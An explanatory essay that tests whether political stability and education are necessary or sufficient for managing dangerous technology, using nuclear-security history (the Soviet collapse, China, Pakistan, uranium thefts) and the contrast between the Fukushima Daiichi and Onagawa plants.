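# Do political stability and education help a society manage the risks of transformative technology?

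## What exactly is the claim, and what would show it to be true or false?

A transformative technology is one powerful enough to change how societies live, or to cause harm on a national or global scale. Nuclear weapons are the oldest clear case, and engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are newer ones. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014), a chapter written for the British government's chief scientific adviser, notes that technology in general has an excellent record. Average income in the United Kingdom rose more than sevenfold over 150 years and life expectancy doubled from about 40 to 80, and those figures already reflect the harm from every accident along the way. Beckstead and Ord worried that the next few decades could bring dangers larger than any in that record.

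Many people assume that a society can handle transformative technology safely only after it has calmed its politics and educated its people. The idea has a respectable history. In the 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan described humanity as growing powerful faster than it was growing wise, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord built his 2020 book *The Precipice* around that thought. If the problem is a lack of wisdom, schools and stable government seem like obvious ways to provide it. But Ord uses "wisdom" to mean the ability to make good decisions about the long-term future. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), a podcast interview about the book, he said that more of it could come from better individual thinking and also from international institutions that keep countries from racing one another. Whether schooling and domestic calm produce that ability has to be checked,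 and the claim as people usually put it is too vague to check, because "stability", "education" and "handle safely" each cover several things that can vary independently.

### Handling a technology safely

Risk-management capacity is a society's ability to prevent, detect, respond to and learn from the dangers of a technology. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, instead divide it into three layers of defence: prevention, which stops a catastrophe from starting; response, which keeps it from becoming global; and resilience, which lets survivors recover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists five parts for AI: identify, resist, absorb, recover and adapt.

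The four-part version usefully separates detection from learning, since a society can do one and fail at the other. In 2007, for example, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a British research facility. Investigators traced the leak to a badly maintained pipe, and workers repaired it. The laboratory got its licence back, but the virus leaked again two weeks later.

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors also give a small formula that helps explain why anyone would look to something as general as stability or education. The probability *p* that a given danger ends in extinction is

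*p = c × g × e*

where *c* is the chance that it causes a catastrophe at all, *g* the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* the chance that the global catastrophe kills everyone. Halving any one of the three halves *p*. A narrow measure, such as a better lock on a laboratory door, mostly works on *c*. A general condition could work on all three at once, and then the effects multiply: if social breakdown made each term only 10% larger, *p* would rise by a third (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 ≈ 1.33). The same formula also shows how a society might do without stability or education. If *c* is tiny because somebody guards the dangerous material extremely well, weakness in the other two terms matters much less.

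### Kinds of stability and kinds of education

Political stability, in the strict sense, means civil order, with no civil war, coup or collapse of the state. A lack of civil order in one place can cause harm in another. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recount that a terrorist attack on a different airport had diverted extra planes to this one. The congestion made it impossible to keep separate routes for taxiing and takeoff, which would have kept the two planes apart.

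Polarisation is the division of citizens or parties into hostile camps within a functioning state. A country can be badly polarised with no coup in prospect, so calling it "stable" can be accurate but misleading. For example, if a health agency asks everyone to stay at home during an outbreak and half the population sees the request as a manoeuvre by the other party, the response can fail even though civil order is intact.

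Peace between states is also different from political stability within them. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the crews of American patrol boats dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The men aboard the submarine were fainting from heat and lack of oxygen, and they thought the charges were real. According to Ord in the Future of Life Institute interview, the captain ordered the torpedo fired and the political officer consented, which would have been enough on any other submarine in the group. But the flotilla commander, Vasili Arkhipov, was aboard this one and talked the captain out of it. Neither country was in civil war or had just had a coup, and highly trained people served on both sides. The danger came from hostility between the two states, which their domestic stability did not remove.

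Education here can mean mass education, science literacy or specialist expertise. Mass education is the schooling of the general population. It could matter because people who can read an evacuation notice are better placed to act on it. Science literacy is the ability to judge technical claims, and a person may finish school without much of it. The *Singapore Consensus* makes a version of this, AI literacy, a goal for AI. AI literacy includes the public's ability to avoid manipulation through propaganda, scams and fake content. Specialist expertise belongs to a small minority, the engineers, doctors, inspectors and officials trained to run dangerous equipment or oversee those who do.

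Political stability and education each have several parts that need to be measured separately. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to score how well a country could withstand AI-assisted cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. It lists peace and democracy among the background conditions that make a country more or less vulnerable, along with state capacity, which is a government's ability to raise revenue, gather information and carry out its decisions. The suggested measures of state capacity include tax revenue as a share of the economy, control of territory and the impartiality of public services. The framework places the supply of chemical and biological specialists under "coping capacity", the ability to respond and recover right after a shock, and AI literacy under "adaptive capacity", the longer-run work of preparing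 and adjusting. A country could do well on one of these and badly on another, and a single score for "stable and educated" would hide the difference.

### Four versions of the claim

The claim that a society needs stability and education could mean at least four things, and different evidence bears on each.

The claim could mean that political stability and education are necessary, so that a society lacking either one never manages the risks of transformative technology. One clear case of a society in turmoil, or a poorly schooled one, that kept a dangerous technology under control would refute this version. Anyone who says a society "must first" become stable and educated is making this version of the claim, even if they don't realize it.

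The claim could mean that political stability and education are sufficient, so that any stable, educated society will manage the risks of transformative technology. Few people say this outright, but those who are surprised when a rich democracy has a serious accident are often assuming it. One stable, educated society that failed to manage these risks would be enough to show that the claim is false.

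The claim could mean that political stability and education help on average. A chaotic state that guarded its warheads well would not refute this, just as a heavy smoker who lives to 95 does not show that smoking is harmless. Testing it requires comparing many societies and accounting for what else differed between them.

Some forms of education or stability could also do harm, even if the average effect is good. In 2001 Australian researchers modified mousepox, a virus that is normally not lethal to mice. Beckstead and Ord report that the change accidentally raised its fatality rate to 60%, even in mice immune to the original strain. Only people with advanced training could have made that mistake. By 2003 another group of specialists had raised the rate to 100% and found therapies that protected the mice, so the same expertise produced both the danger and part of the remedy. Stability may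 also do both good and harm, since an orderly state can keep a weapons programme funded and secret for decades.

An invented example shows how these versions of the claim differ. Forty societies each face a technological crisis. Of the 20 that are politically stable, 16 manage the crisis, and of the 20 that are unstable, 8 do. Stability is not necessary here, since 8 unstable societies succeeded, nor is it sufficient, since 4 stable ones failed. Yet the stable societies succeeded twice as often, 80% against 40%. It would be a mistake to conclude from the 8 successes that stability is unimportant, or from the doubled rate that unstable societies should not try to manage such crises until they are stable.

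Testing the necessary version requires defining "stable" before looking at who succeeded. Otherwise, any counterexample can be dismissed by saying that the 8 must have been "stable enough" after all, which makes the claim true by definition and unable to predict anything. A weaker claim, that some minimum level of stability is necessary, still holds when stability is defined in advance, because a territory with no functioning authority can hardly inspect a laboratory. But that minimum is low, and it doesn't support the view that a country must overcome its ordinary political conflicts first.

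### Risk factors and security factors

Writers on the long-term future mostly make the third version of the claim, using a vocabulary that Ord introduced. Beckstead and Ord use "existential risk" to mean a risk that threatens to end humanity early or to destroy most of its potential for good. *Existential risk factor*, a reference entry last edited in 2022, defines a risk factor as something that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe and a security factor as something that lowers it. Neither has to be able to cause or prevent a catastrophe by itself.

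In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020), Ord explained how to size such a factor. He imagined a button that would remove all chance of war between great powers for the coming century and leave the rest of the world unchanged, then asked how much lower the total existential risk would be. He guessed about a tenth lower. Since he put the total at one in six, the reduction would be roughly one in sixty, or a little over 1.5 percentage points, which is far more than the risk he attributes to asteroids. The contributions of different factors do not add up to the total, because removing one factor can eliminate some of the same risk as removing another.

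The method also helps explain how a mild, general influence could matter. In the same interview, Ord put the chance of losing control of the future to AI at about 10% over the century, and the chance of existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic at about one in thirty. A security factor that cut each risk by a tenth would remove about 1.3 percentage points of risk in total. Ord put the risk from natural pandemics at around one in ten thousand, so cutting it by a tenth would remove only about 0.001 percentage points. Whether stability or education is an important security factor therefore depends largely on whether it reduces the biggest risks, and much less on whether it is good for a society in general.

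All of these figures are Ord's own careful judgements, and he presents them that way. He is even more tentative about education, telling Wiblin and colleagues that better education "could be" a security factor but giving no estimate. He immediately added that this whole line of thought is dangerous, because it lets people relabel the good works they already favoured as protection against catastrophe. *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead, 2013) had earlier distinguished such broad efforts from targeted ones like deflecting an asteroid. The effect of education may also reverse, with more schooling lowering risk up to some level and more advanced training raising it beyond that.

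A security factor in this sense is something that lowers the risk of existential catastrophe in particular. Evidence that something reduces deaths from accidents or epidemics is only indirect evidence that it is a security factor.

### Why the evidence is weak

There are few real cases, which makes it hard to rule out luck. In the invented example, if stability made no difference and successes fell at random, the stable societies would have a lead of 16 to 8 or wider only about once in ninety tries. With five societies in each group and 4 successes against 2, the success rates are the same, but luck would produce a lead at least that wide about one time in four. The number of states that have held nuclear weapons through internal upheaval is closer to the second situation than to the first. Gandhi and colleagues had a related problem when they tried their framework on Australia. They could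 not tell whether Australia's performance was adequate because they had no ideal standard of resilience and no scores for other countries on the same scale.

Survivorship bias also makes the claim harder to test. We can only study societies in a world that has never suffered an existential catastrophe. Even the Black Death, which killed between a quarter and a half of the people of Europe, did not cause civilisation there to collapse. We therefore cannot compare societies that prevented an existential catastrophe with societies that did not.

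Humanity's long survival puts an upper limit on the risk from natural dangers. Beckstead and Ord note that humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural dangers had had a 1-in-500 chance of wiping them out in each century, the odds of lasting this long would have been (1 − 1/500)²⁰⁰⁰, which is under 2%. The same reasoning gives almost no information about the risk from technology, because that record begins in 1945. Even at a risk of one in six per century, humanity would have had about an 86% chance of surviving the eight decades since then.

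Near misses provide some of the missing evidence, but they are hard to classify as successes or failures. President Kennedy later put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". The submarine incident could count as a success because the crew fired no torpedo, or as a failure because so much depended on where one officer happened to be. Ord adds that the captain might have backed down even without him.

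Then there are confounders. A confounder is a third factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, and so produces a misleading correlation. Suppose that half of the 40 invented societies are rich, and that they divide like this:

| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Rich | 15 of 15 manage | 5 of 5 manage |
| Poor | 1 of 5 manages | 3 of 15 manage |
| All | 16 of 20 manage | 8 of 20 manage |

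The bottom row is the original result. Within each row above it, stability makes no difference. Every rich society manages the risks, and so does one in five poor ones, whether stable or not. Stable societies did better overall only because more of them were rich. Real data are never this clean. The opposite error, which is just as easy to make, is to hold constant a mediator, a factor through which the cause has its effect. If stability works by allowing a competent regulator to survive, a comparison that holds the regulator constant will hide a real benefit.

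Causation may also run the other way, from managing risks well to stability and education. A government that handles a disaster well may stay in office and keep its schools open as a result, while a botched response can bring a government down. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make a similar point on a larger scale, listing catastrophes themselves among the risk factors because one disaster weakens the defences against the next. If we only know that stable countries have good safety records at a single point in time, we can't tell which came first.

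The last difficulty is applying evidence from hazards that researchers can count, which are mostly natural or local, to new technologies. There is some case for doing so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how measures in one domain can strengthen resilience in others, for instance when institutions share data and real-time information, though it presents this as a positive scenario and not as a measured effect. But the dangers arise differently. Unlike a flood, a pathogen may be designed to defeat defenses such as vaccines, and people working on an unfamiliar technology may not know that there is anything to guard against. If literate villages lose fewer people to floods, that is evidence about how people respond to a hazard. It might apply to an engineered epidemic to the extent that survival there also depends on households acting on a warning, but it has very little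 bearing on whether anyone stops the pathogen from being made.

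## What happened to weapons of mass destruction when the states that held them were in turmoil?

France, China, the Soviet Union and Pakistan all went through severe political crises that affected their nuclear weapons, but none is known to have lost a working weapon. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) collects studies of all four. Its introduction counts nine states that have built nuclear weapons (leaving out Israel, which has never confirmed having any), so nearly half of them had such a crisis. If political stability were necessary for managing a dangerous technology, states that went through coups or collapse while holding nuclear weapons should have lost control of them.

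Nikolai Sokov, who wrote the book's Soviet chapter, distinguishes two ways a government can lose control of its weapons. It loses physical control when a weapon passes into the wrong hands, and control over use when the people entitled to order or refuse a launch no longer have that power. Control over use can fail completely even while the weapons are safe in their bunkers. Securing the material used to make weapons is a separate problem, and it has the worst record of the three.

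### Algeria, 1961

In April 1961 France was fighting to hold Algeria, and President Charles de Gaulle had begun to speak openly of letting it become independent. On the night of 21 April four generals who opposed him seized Algiers, and they soon had about 25,000 troops supporting them. Meanwhile, French engineers were preparing their country's fourth nuclear test near Reggan, in the Algerian Sahara.

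Bruno Tertrais pieced together what happened next from memoirs and interviews. On the first morning of the putsch, de Gaulle brought forward the test, which the atomic energy commission had just postponed to 1 May because the device needed more work. General Maurice Challe, who led the rebels, telephoned General Jean Thiry, who commanded the tests, and asked him to keep the "little bomb" for them. Thiry gave a vague answer and hesitated for about a day. His base depended on Algiers for supplies, and the commander of French forces in the Sahara had sided with the rebels. Some of the armoured troops at Reggan also sympathised with the rebels, so the base's colonel kept them out in the desert on the pretext of an exercise. By one account, an engineer then drove the core of the device to the test tower in his Citroën 2CV while the guarded convoy travelled empty. The test went ahead in bad weather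 soon after six in the morning on 25 April, and largely fizzled. Nobody at the base knew that the generals in Algiers had given up about four hours earlier.

Tertrais doubts that de Gaulle's motive for detonating the French bomb was to keep it from the rebels, although that account circulated for decades. Three men close to the president remembered that he wanted to show the rebels and the world who was in charge. There is no sign that the generals planned to capture the device, and they could hardly have used it as a weapon if they had captured it. But fear of capture seems to have influenced Thiry's choice of day for the detonation.

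The device stayed out of the generals' hands mainly because the putsch lasted only three days, and French nuclear security probably deserves little credit. If the putsch had succeeded, the base at Reggan would have come under the generals' command with the rest of the army, and they would not have needed to storm it.

### China in the Cultural Revolution

China's upheaval lasted far longer. Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966, officially to purge the Communist Party of "revisionists". That September, engineers at the main nuclear weapons complex, in the western province of Qinghai, split into rival factions. In October the newly formed missile force fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead over populated parts of the country, and the warhead exploded on target. Mark Stokes, who wrote the Chinese chapter, reports that some people thought the launch was unauthorised. Nie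 Rongzhen, the head of the programme, later wrote that the consequences of a failure would have been "too ghastly to contemplate".

Early in 1967 a radical group led by Mao's nephew tried to occupy nuclear facilities by force, and Nie had the group intercepted. The military commander in Xinjiang threatened to take over the test site unless Mao restrained the Red Guards, the young militants of the movement. In Qinghai's capital, soldiers killed 169 civilians while retaking a newspaper building. In March, Premier Zhou Enlai authorised martial law in the province and put the army in charge of the weapons factory. Three months later China tested its first hydrogen bomb.

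Two things seem to have kept the warheads under control. A separate unit called 22 Base looked after them and did not answer to the missile force, so the missile force had no control over the warheads in peacetime. The army also still obeyed the leaders in Beijing. Mao had started the turmoil himself and could limit it, so this case is very different from one where the state has ceased to exist.

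China also became more careful about guarding its weapons afterwards, even while the country was in chaos. By 1969 the army was moving its central stockpile to tunnels under a mountain in Shaanxi, where it still keeps most warheads, separate from the missiles. Stokes attributes much of this caution to the Cultural Revolution, though he says fear of a Soviet attack may also explain the move.

The Chinese case bears on education too. China's universities stopped admitting new students in 1966, and most did not resume for years. During that time the country kept its warheads and built a more powerful kind, relying on a small group of specialists trained earlier and very little on the schooling of the wider population.

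### The Soviet collapse

The Soviet Union is the hardest test because the state that owned the weapons disappeared. It had about 30,000 nuclear warheads and went through three crises of control in two and a half years.

In January 1990, nationalists reportedly tried to seize nuclear weapons during violent unrest in Baku, the capital of Soviet Azerbaijan. A participant told Sokov that a crowd had blocked the runway as bombers prepared to fly the weapons out, and that the military had heard that armed men were on their way. The captain of the lead bomber had its cannon fire into the concrete, first near the aircraft and then closer to the crowd, until people ran. A second source confirmed the outline of this account. Reports of other attacks in Azerbaijan at that time are much less reliable, and it isn't clear how many incidents there were.

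The government then withdrew its tactical (shorter-range) nuclear weapons from almost every republic outside Russia, and this probably mattered more than the cannon. It seems to have finished by the spring of 1991, so when the Soviet Union broke into 15 states at the end of that year, 11 of them had no nuclear weapons to quarrel over.

In August 1991 senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB (the secret service), tried to overthrow President Mikhail Gorbachev. They cut off all communications at his holiday house and took away his portable console for authorising a nuclear launch. He did not regain control of it for about 73 hours. The defence minister and the chief of the general staff had the two other consoles, and Sokov argues that these gained full powers once the president's had gone silent. The plotters put the nuclear forces on high alert for several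 hours. One airman later recalled crews loading nuclear weapons onto aircraft in the Soviet Far East, which he could not remember happening before.

The book contains two accounts of what restrained the plotters, and they are hard to reconcile. Tertrais writes that the commanders of the three strategic services decided to cut the plotters out of the nuclear command network. In Sokov's account, those commanders did not support the coup, but the plotters could bypass them and did so with the alert order. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because much about the system is still secret. No weapon left its guards in those three days, but control over use failed, and that took the collusion of only three officials at the top of the state.

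When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic warheads were in Ukraine, about 1,400 in Kazakhstan and far fewer in Belarus. The new states set up a joint military command, but it had to answer to four heads of state on nuclear matters, so in practice none of them controlled it. Officers had to decide which country they served. In February 1992 about half the officers of a heavy bomber division in Ukraine swore allegiance to Ukraine, and in May the staff of two nuclear weapon stores did the same. According to Sokov, this gave Ukraine physical control of some weapons, but not the codes to arm them.

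Ukraine had promised to be a non-nuclear state, but once independence was close its military planners looked into keeping the weapons. Russian experts thought Ukraine could take operational control of them in about nine months. The Ukrainian study advised against it because the country would have needed a whole industry to produce and maintain warheads and missiles. Kazakhstan had no such industry at all. Sokov gives these practical obstacles a good deal of weight, but gives more to the United States, which told the new states very early that it would judge them by whether they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. Ukraine bargained hard, and in 1994 it agreed to give up its warheads in return for compensation and assurances about its borders. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent the last of their warheads to Russia. Russia broke its assurances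 to Ukraine when it seized Crimea in 2014 and again when it invaded in 2022, so the next state in Ukraine's position will have reason to doubt a similar offer.

For several years, Russia could not have shown that all its warheads had arrived, even if they had. The authorities had moved the weapons in a hurry, often to whichever store was nearest or had room, and the bookkeeping suffered. Apparently nobody tried to match the records to actual weapons until 1996. In 1997 Alexander Lebed, a retired general who had briefly run Russia's Security Council, claimed that his staff had found only 48 of 132 portable nuclear devices. The head of his inquiry said in 2004 that it had since matched all the records to weapons, and Sokov sees no reason to doubt him.

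### Uranium on a balcony

Highly enriched uranium and plutonium fared worse than the weapons themselves. The Soviet system for guarding these materials was designed to stop foreign spies. Theft was a minor concern because a thief could not have found a buyer at home or carried the material abroad. In 1992 the borders opened, inflation reached an estimated 2,200%, and the salaries and savings of people who had been among the country's most privileged workers became almost worthless.

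Leonid Smirnov worked at a nuclear fuel plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, and had read that nuclear material was worth a lot of money. Over five months in 1992, he took home about 1.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium and kept it in a jar on his balcony. He took amounts small enough to pass as normal production losses, and no guard or auditor noticed. The police found the uranium only because Smirnov ran into three friends at the railway station just as officers came to arrest them for something else.

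There were other cases. *Beyond Crises*, Bunn's closing chapter in the same book, reproduces the International Atomic Energy Agency's list of 18 incidents with highly enriched uranium or plutonium between 1993 and 2007, all confirmed by the governments concerned. Three were accidental losses. Ten of the other 15 came to light between May 1993 and June 1995, a rate of nearly five a year. The remaining five came to light between then and the end of 2007, about one every two and a half years. The early group includes the three largest: nearly 3 kilograms of uranium in St Petersburg, 2.7 in Prague and 1.7 in Moscow.

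The comparison is rough. At least two of the ten incidents belong to a single smuggling case, and the dates are when authorities found the material, which may be long after the theft. The list also omits Podolsk and two thefts from Russian naval facilities in 1993. Even so, the clustering of incidents in the years just after the collapse is hard to dismiss.

Sokov and Bunn both resist blaming these thefts on political turmoil. Sokov blames the economic transition, which gave people a reason to steal and a way to sell. He is right about the mechanism, and a country that opened its markets without a political collapse would presumably face some of the same temptations. In this case, though, the collapse brought sudden reform, ruined public finances and weakened the police all at once. Poverty and weak policing therefore look more like mediators, through which the collapse led to theft, than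 confounders.

### What the American money bought

Late in 1991 the US Congress passed a law, sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, that let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on helping the Soviet Union and its successors secure and destroy their weapons. The programme, usually called Nunn-Lugar, went on for more than two decades and grew far beyond that sum. It paid for secure transport and storage, and for dismantling missiles, bombers and submarines. Its managers counted more than 7,500 deactivated strategic warheads. In 1994 an American team flew roughly 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of a poorly protected plant in Kazakhstan. A related international centre in Moscow paid weapons scientists to do civilian research, so that they would be less tempted to sell their skills. (Specialists from the Soviet biological weapons programme were a similar worry.)

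The warhead count is large, but it is weak evidence that the programme reduced the risk of theft. Russia would have retired some of those warheads anyway, because it could not afford to maintain them all and had agreed to reductions by treaty. The Kazakh uranium is better evidence, because the programme removed a specific stock that someone could have stolen.

The Nunn-Lugar law, passed in the winter of 1991–92, also came too late to do much to help Russia gain control of the Soviet arsenal. By the middle of 1992, according to Sokov, Russia either controlled all the Soviet nuclear assets or was firmly on the way to doing so. Nor can the money have kept Soviet officers at their posts in 1990 and 1991. It mattered more afterwards, in Ukraine's decision to give up its weapons and in the slow building of a system that could stop thefts like Smirnov's.

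### South Africa removes the problem

South Africa destroyed its nuclear weapons before power changed hands. Its white-minority government had secretly built six bombs. F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled after becoming president in 1989, and the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state in 1991. He told the public about the bombs in 1993, a year before the first election in which all South Africans could vote. De Klerk attributed the decision to the end of the Cold War and the departure of Cuban troops from Angola. Critics suspected that his government did not want to leave a bomb to its successors, which could also be true.

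Thousands of people died in political conflict during these years, so South Africa doesn't fit well with the view that a country must settle its politics before it can disarm. The approaching change of power may even have hastened the decision to disarm. But the state was still working normally. The government could count on its engineers to carry out the order, and foreign inspectors could check the result.

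After South Africa destroyed its bombs, hundreds of kilograms of their uranium remained at a site called Pelindaba. In 2007, when the country had been a democracy for 13 years, two teams of armed men attacked the site. Bunn recounts that one team got through a 10,000-volt fence, disabled the intrusion detectors, shot a worker in the emergency control centre and left without meeting the site's security force. The attackers took no uranium, but the guards had failed to stop them even though South Africa was far calmer in 2007 than in 1990.

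### Pakistan and the Khan network

In Pakistan the army has looked after the nuclear weapons through repeated changes of government. Of the country's coups in 1958, 1977 and 1999, only the last came when it had these weapons. When the military ruler Zia ul-Haq died suddenly in 1988, the new president kept the nuclear programme's secret files himself rather than give them to the prime minister. He passed them to the army when he had to leave office in 1993.

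Feroz Hassan Khan, who wrote the book's chapter on Pakistan, argues that the turmoil there never seriously threatened control of the weapons. Bunn finds this partly reassuring but notes that militants have fought their way into the army's headquarters and a major naval base, apparently with help from insiders. The arrangement also has a political drawback. Tertrais observes that the bomb strengthened military rule in Pakistan, whereas in France it strengthened civilian rule.

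Pakistan's biggest failure of control came from the head of its uranium enrichment programme, Abdul Qadir Khan (no relation to the chapter's author), rather than from a mob or a coup. Khan was a metallurgist with a European doctorate. From the late 1980s until 2003, he and his associates sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Sokolski and Tertrais report that the network also copied three warhead designs, at least one of which went to Libya. The chapter on Pakistan in their book does not cover these sales, so its reassuring conclusion applies to the warheads but not to the knowledge of how to make them.

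Political instability may have helped make the Khan network possible, since weak civilian governments could not investigate a programme that the army and Khan, a national hero, kept to themselves. But a programme so secret that nobody audits it can leak in a stable country too. Khan's sales continued under both elected governments and military rule, and much of the equipment came from firms and middlemen in stable, prosperous countries such as Switzerland and Germany.

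Fewer than half of Pakistanis aged ten and over could read when the country tested its nuclear weapons in 1998. Like China, Pakistan kept its warheads under guard without mass education. Wider education probably would not have stopped Khan either, since he was already highly educated.

### What did the work?

Political stability is not strictly necessary for keeping control of warheads. The Soviet Union had a coup and then ceased to exist, which counts as instability under any definition chosen in advance, yet its warheads seem to have stayed in the hands of governments.

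The weapons stayed under control partly because particular people were guarding them. Sokov calls the motivation of military personnel the strongest defence in a political upheaval. A special directorate of the defence ministry looked after Soviet warheads, much as 22 Base looked after China's, and these units kept working when much else had stopped. That supports the weaker claim that some minimum of order is necessary, but the minimum can be as small as a few thousand disciplined soldiers who know whose orders to follow. Sokov thinks the greatest danger comes when the state to which they swore loyalty disappears, because they can then hand the weapons to whomever they like. Some of them did have to choose in 1992, but fortunately they chose between two governments that were both talking to Washington.

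Moving the weapons early also helped a great deal, because warheads that had already left a region could not be seized there. Outside pressure helped too, as did outside money later. Luck is harder to measure, but it surely played a part. The Algiers putsch was brief, the crowd in Baku ran away, and the police in Podolsk caught Smirnov because they happened to be looking for his friends.

The record of no lost weapons shows that turmoil doesn't always lead to disaster, but the risk could still be unacceptably high. If every severe crisis in a nuclear state carried a one-in-four chance of losing a weapon, four states would all come through without a loss about 32% of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). Even if the chance were one in two, all four would escape about once in 16 tries.

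The absence of known thefts is also weak evidence because people tend to discover missing material by accident. Sokov thinks uranium seized in Georgia in 2006 was probably a sample from a larger batch that someone had stolen years before and hidden. In 2011, police in Moldova arrested smugglers who claimed they could supply nine kilograms of uranium. The atomic energy agency stopped publishing its list of such incidents after 2008. Bunn says the US government regards as confirmed a significant number of further cases that are still classified.

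Bunn blames complacency more than turmoil, meaning the belief that theft is unlikely and that existing security is good enough. In the 1950s and 1960s, the United States had no rules on how private companies had to protect weapons-usable material. In the mid-1960s, hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium went missing from a plant in Pennsylvania. Bunn thinks it more likely than not that senior managers had passed it to Israel, though no one has proved this. If he is right, one company in a stable, well-educated democracy lost many times more uranium than the agency's entire list records. American security usually improved after a scandal or an attack, then slackened again.

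His argument is a good reason not to treat stability as a safeguard, but a weaker reason to stop worrying about collapse, because the dangers of complacency and turmoil can add up. Soviet plants had weak defences against insiders well before 1991, but this did little harm until the collapse gave people a motive to steal.

It is also doubtful that the next collapse would go as well. Sokov points out that in 1991 one country had both the influence to tell the new states what it wanted and the money to reward them for complying. With several rival powers, a breakaway government that wanted to keep its warheads could seek support from another one.

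## Why have stable, well-educated countries still had technological disasters?

Japan in 2011 was one of the most stable and best-educated countries in the world. It had been at peace for 65 years, nearly all its young people finished secondary school, and its engineers had decades of experience with nuclear power. On 11 March, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and the tsunami that followed led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and more than 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The disaster shows that political stability and education are not sufficient for managing a dangerous technology. The Onagawa nuclear plant, further up the coast, is an unusually good comparison for working out what was missing, because the same earthquake and tsunami struck it and it shut down safely.

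### Two plants on one coast

In *Onagawa*, Meshkati and Ryu (2014) point out that the Onagawa and Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plants had the same regulator and similar types of reactor. Onagawa was 60 kilometres closer to the epicentre, and the tsunami was at least as high there. The comparison is imperfect because Daiichi's reactors started up in the 1970s and Onagawa's between 1984 and 2002.

| | Fukushima Daiichi | Onagawa |
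|---|---|---|
| Height of the site | 10 m | 14.8 m |
| Height of the tsunami | about 13 m | about 13 m |
| Outside power lines lost | 7 of 7 | 4 of 5 |
| Outcome | three meltdowns | safe shutdown |

Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco), which owned Daiichi, built the plant on a bluff that was originally 35 metres high. In 1967 it cut 25 metres off the top, which saved construction costs and made it easier to bring in equipment.

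Tohoku Electric, the owner of Onagawa, at first expected a tsunami of only about 3 metres. *Tsunami evaluation and countermeasures at Onagawa Nuclear Power Plant* (Sasagawa and Hirata, 2012) gives the company's own account of its planning. The company already favoured a site at an elevation of about 15 metres, but it asked a committee of nine experts to consider the danger from tsunamis. They warned that an earthquake further south, like those of 869 and 1611, might cause a higher tsunami than the recent ones on record, and they agreed that about 15 metres would be enough. In the 1980s the company's employees searched the plain around Sendai for traces of the 869 tsunami. The company raised its estimate to 9.1 metres, and in 2002 to 13.6 metres.

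Tepco's decision in 1967 was less reckless than it looks now. Its designers also expected a tsunami of about 3 metres, so a site at 10 metres must have seemed more than high enough. The worse failure came later, when the estimates rose. In 2008 Tepco's own engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at Daiichi. Managers sent the question to outside engineers for more study and built no new defences. They gave the regulator the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. Japanese courts later acquitted Tepco's executives of criminal negligence because they judged the forecast too uncertain to have obliged the executives to shut the plant. Even so, Tepco did not lack expertise, since its engineers had calculated roughly the right height three years before the tsunami.

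A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so its cooling pumps need electricity for days. At Daiichi, the earthquake cut off the outside supply, and the tsunami then flooded the emergency generators and batteries. Onagawa kept one outside power line, as Nuclear Engineering International reported, and the tsunami did not reach its main buildings overland. Obonai, Watanabe and Hirata (2014) describe how the plant reached cold shutdown, in which the cooling water stays below boiling point, without releasing any radioactive material. The earthquake had lowered the ground by about a metre, leaving the site less than a metre above the tsunami, and some seawater entered a basement through an intake channel.

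Meshkati and Ryu credit the survival of Tohoku Electric's plant to the company's safety culture, especially the influence of Yanosuke Hirai, a vice president from 1960 to 1975 who was adamant about protection against natural disasters. They may well be right about Hirai, but it is easy to find an admirable culture in a plant that survived. Tepco also owned a second plant nearby, Fukushima Daini, where the tsunami destroyed the seawater pumps. According to NS Energy, Daini still had power from an outside line, and its operators improvised a cold shutdown of all four reactors. Tepco's culture doesn't easily explain why Daiichi failed and Daini did not. Physical margins, some of them due to luck, explain part of the difference among the three plants.

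In July 2012, a commission of inquiry set up by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima nuclear accident "profoundly manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, Tepco. The nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The commission found that the agency and Tepco had both known since 2006 that the plant could lose all power if a tsunami rose above the level of the site, and the agency did not make Tepco act. Tepco also lobbied and put forward alternative studies to delay stricter rules. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control.

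Long political stability may even have contributed to the regulatory capture, since the same ministry and the same few companies had dealt with one another for decades with little disruption. But the same captured regulator also oversaw the Onagawa plant. Weak regulation left each company to decide how safe to be, and only Onagawa's operator decided well.

### Chernobyl

The Soviet Union had no coup or civil war between Stalin's death in 1953 and the upheavals of its last years. Almost everyone could read, and the country trained very large numbers of engineers. Its worst nuclear accident happened in that period, at the Chernobyl plant in Ukraine on 26 April 1986.

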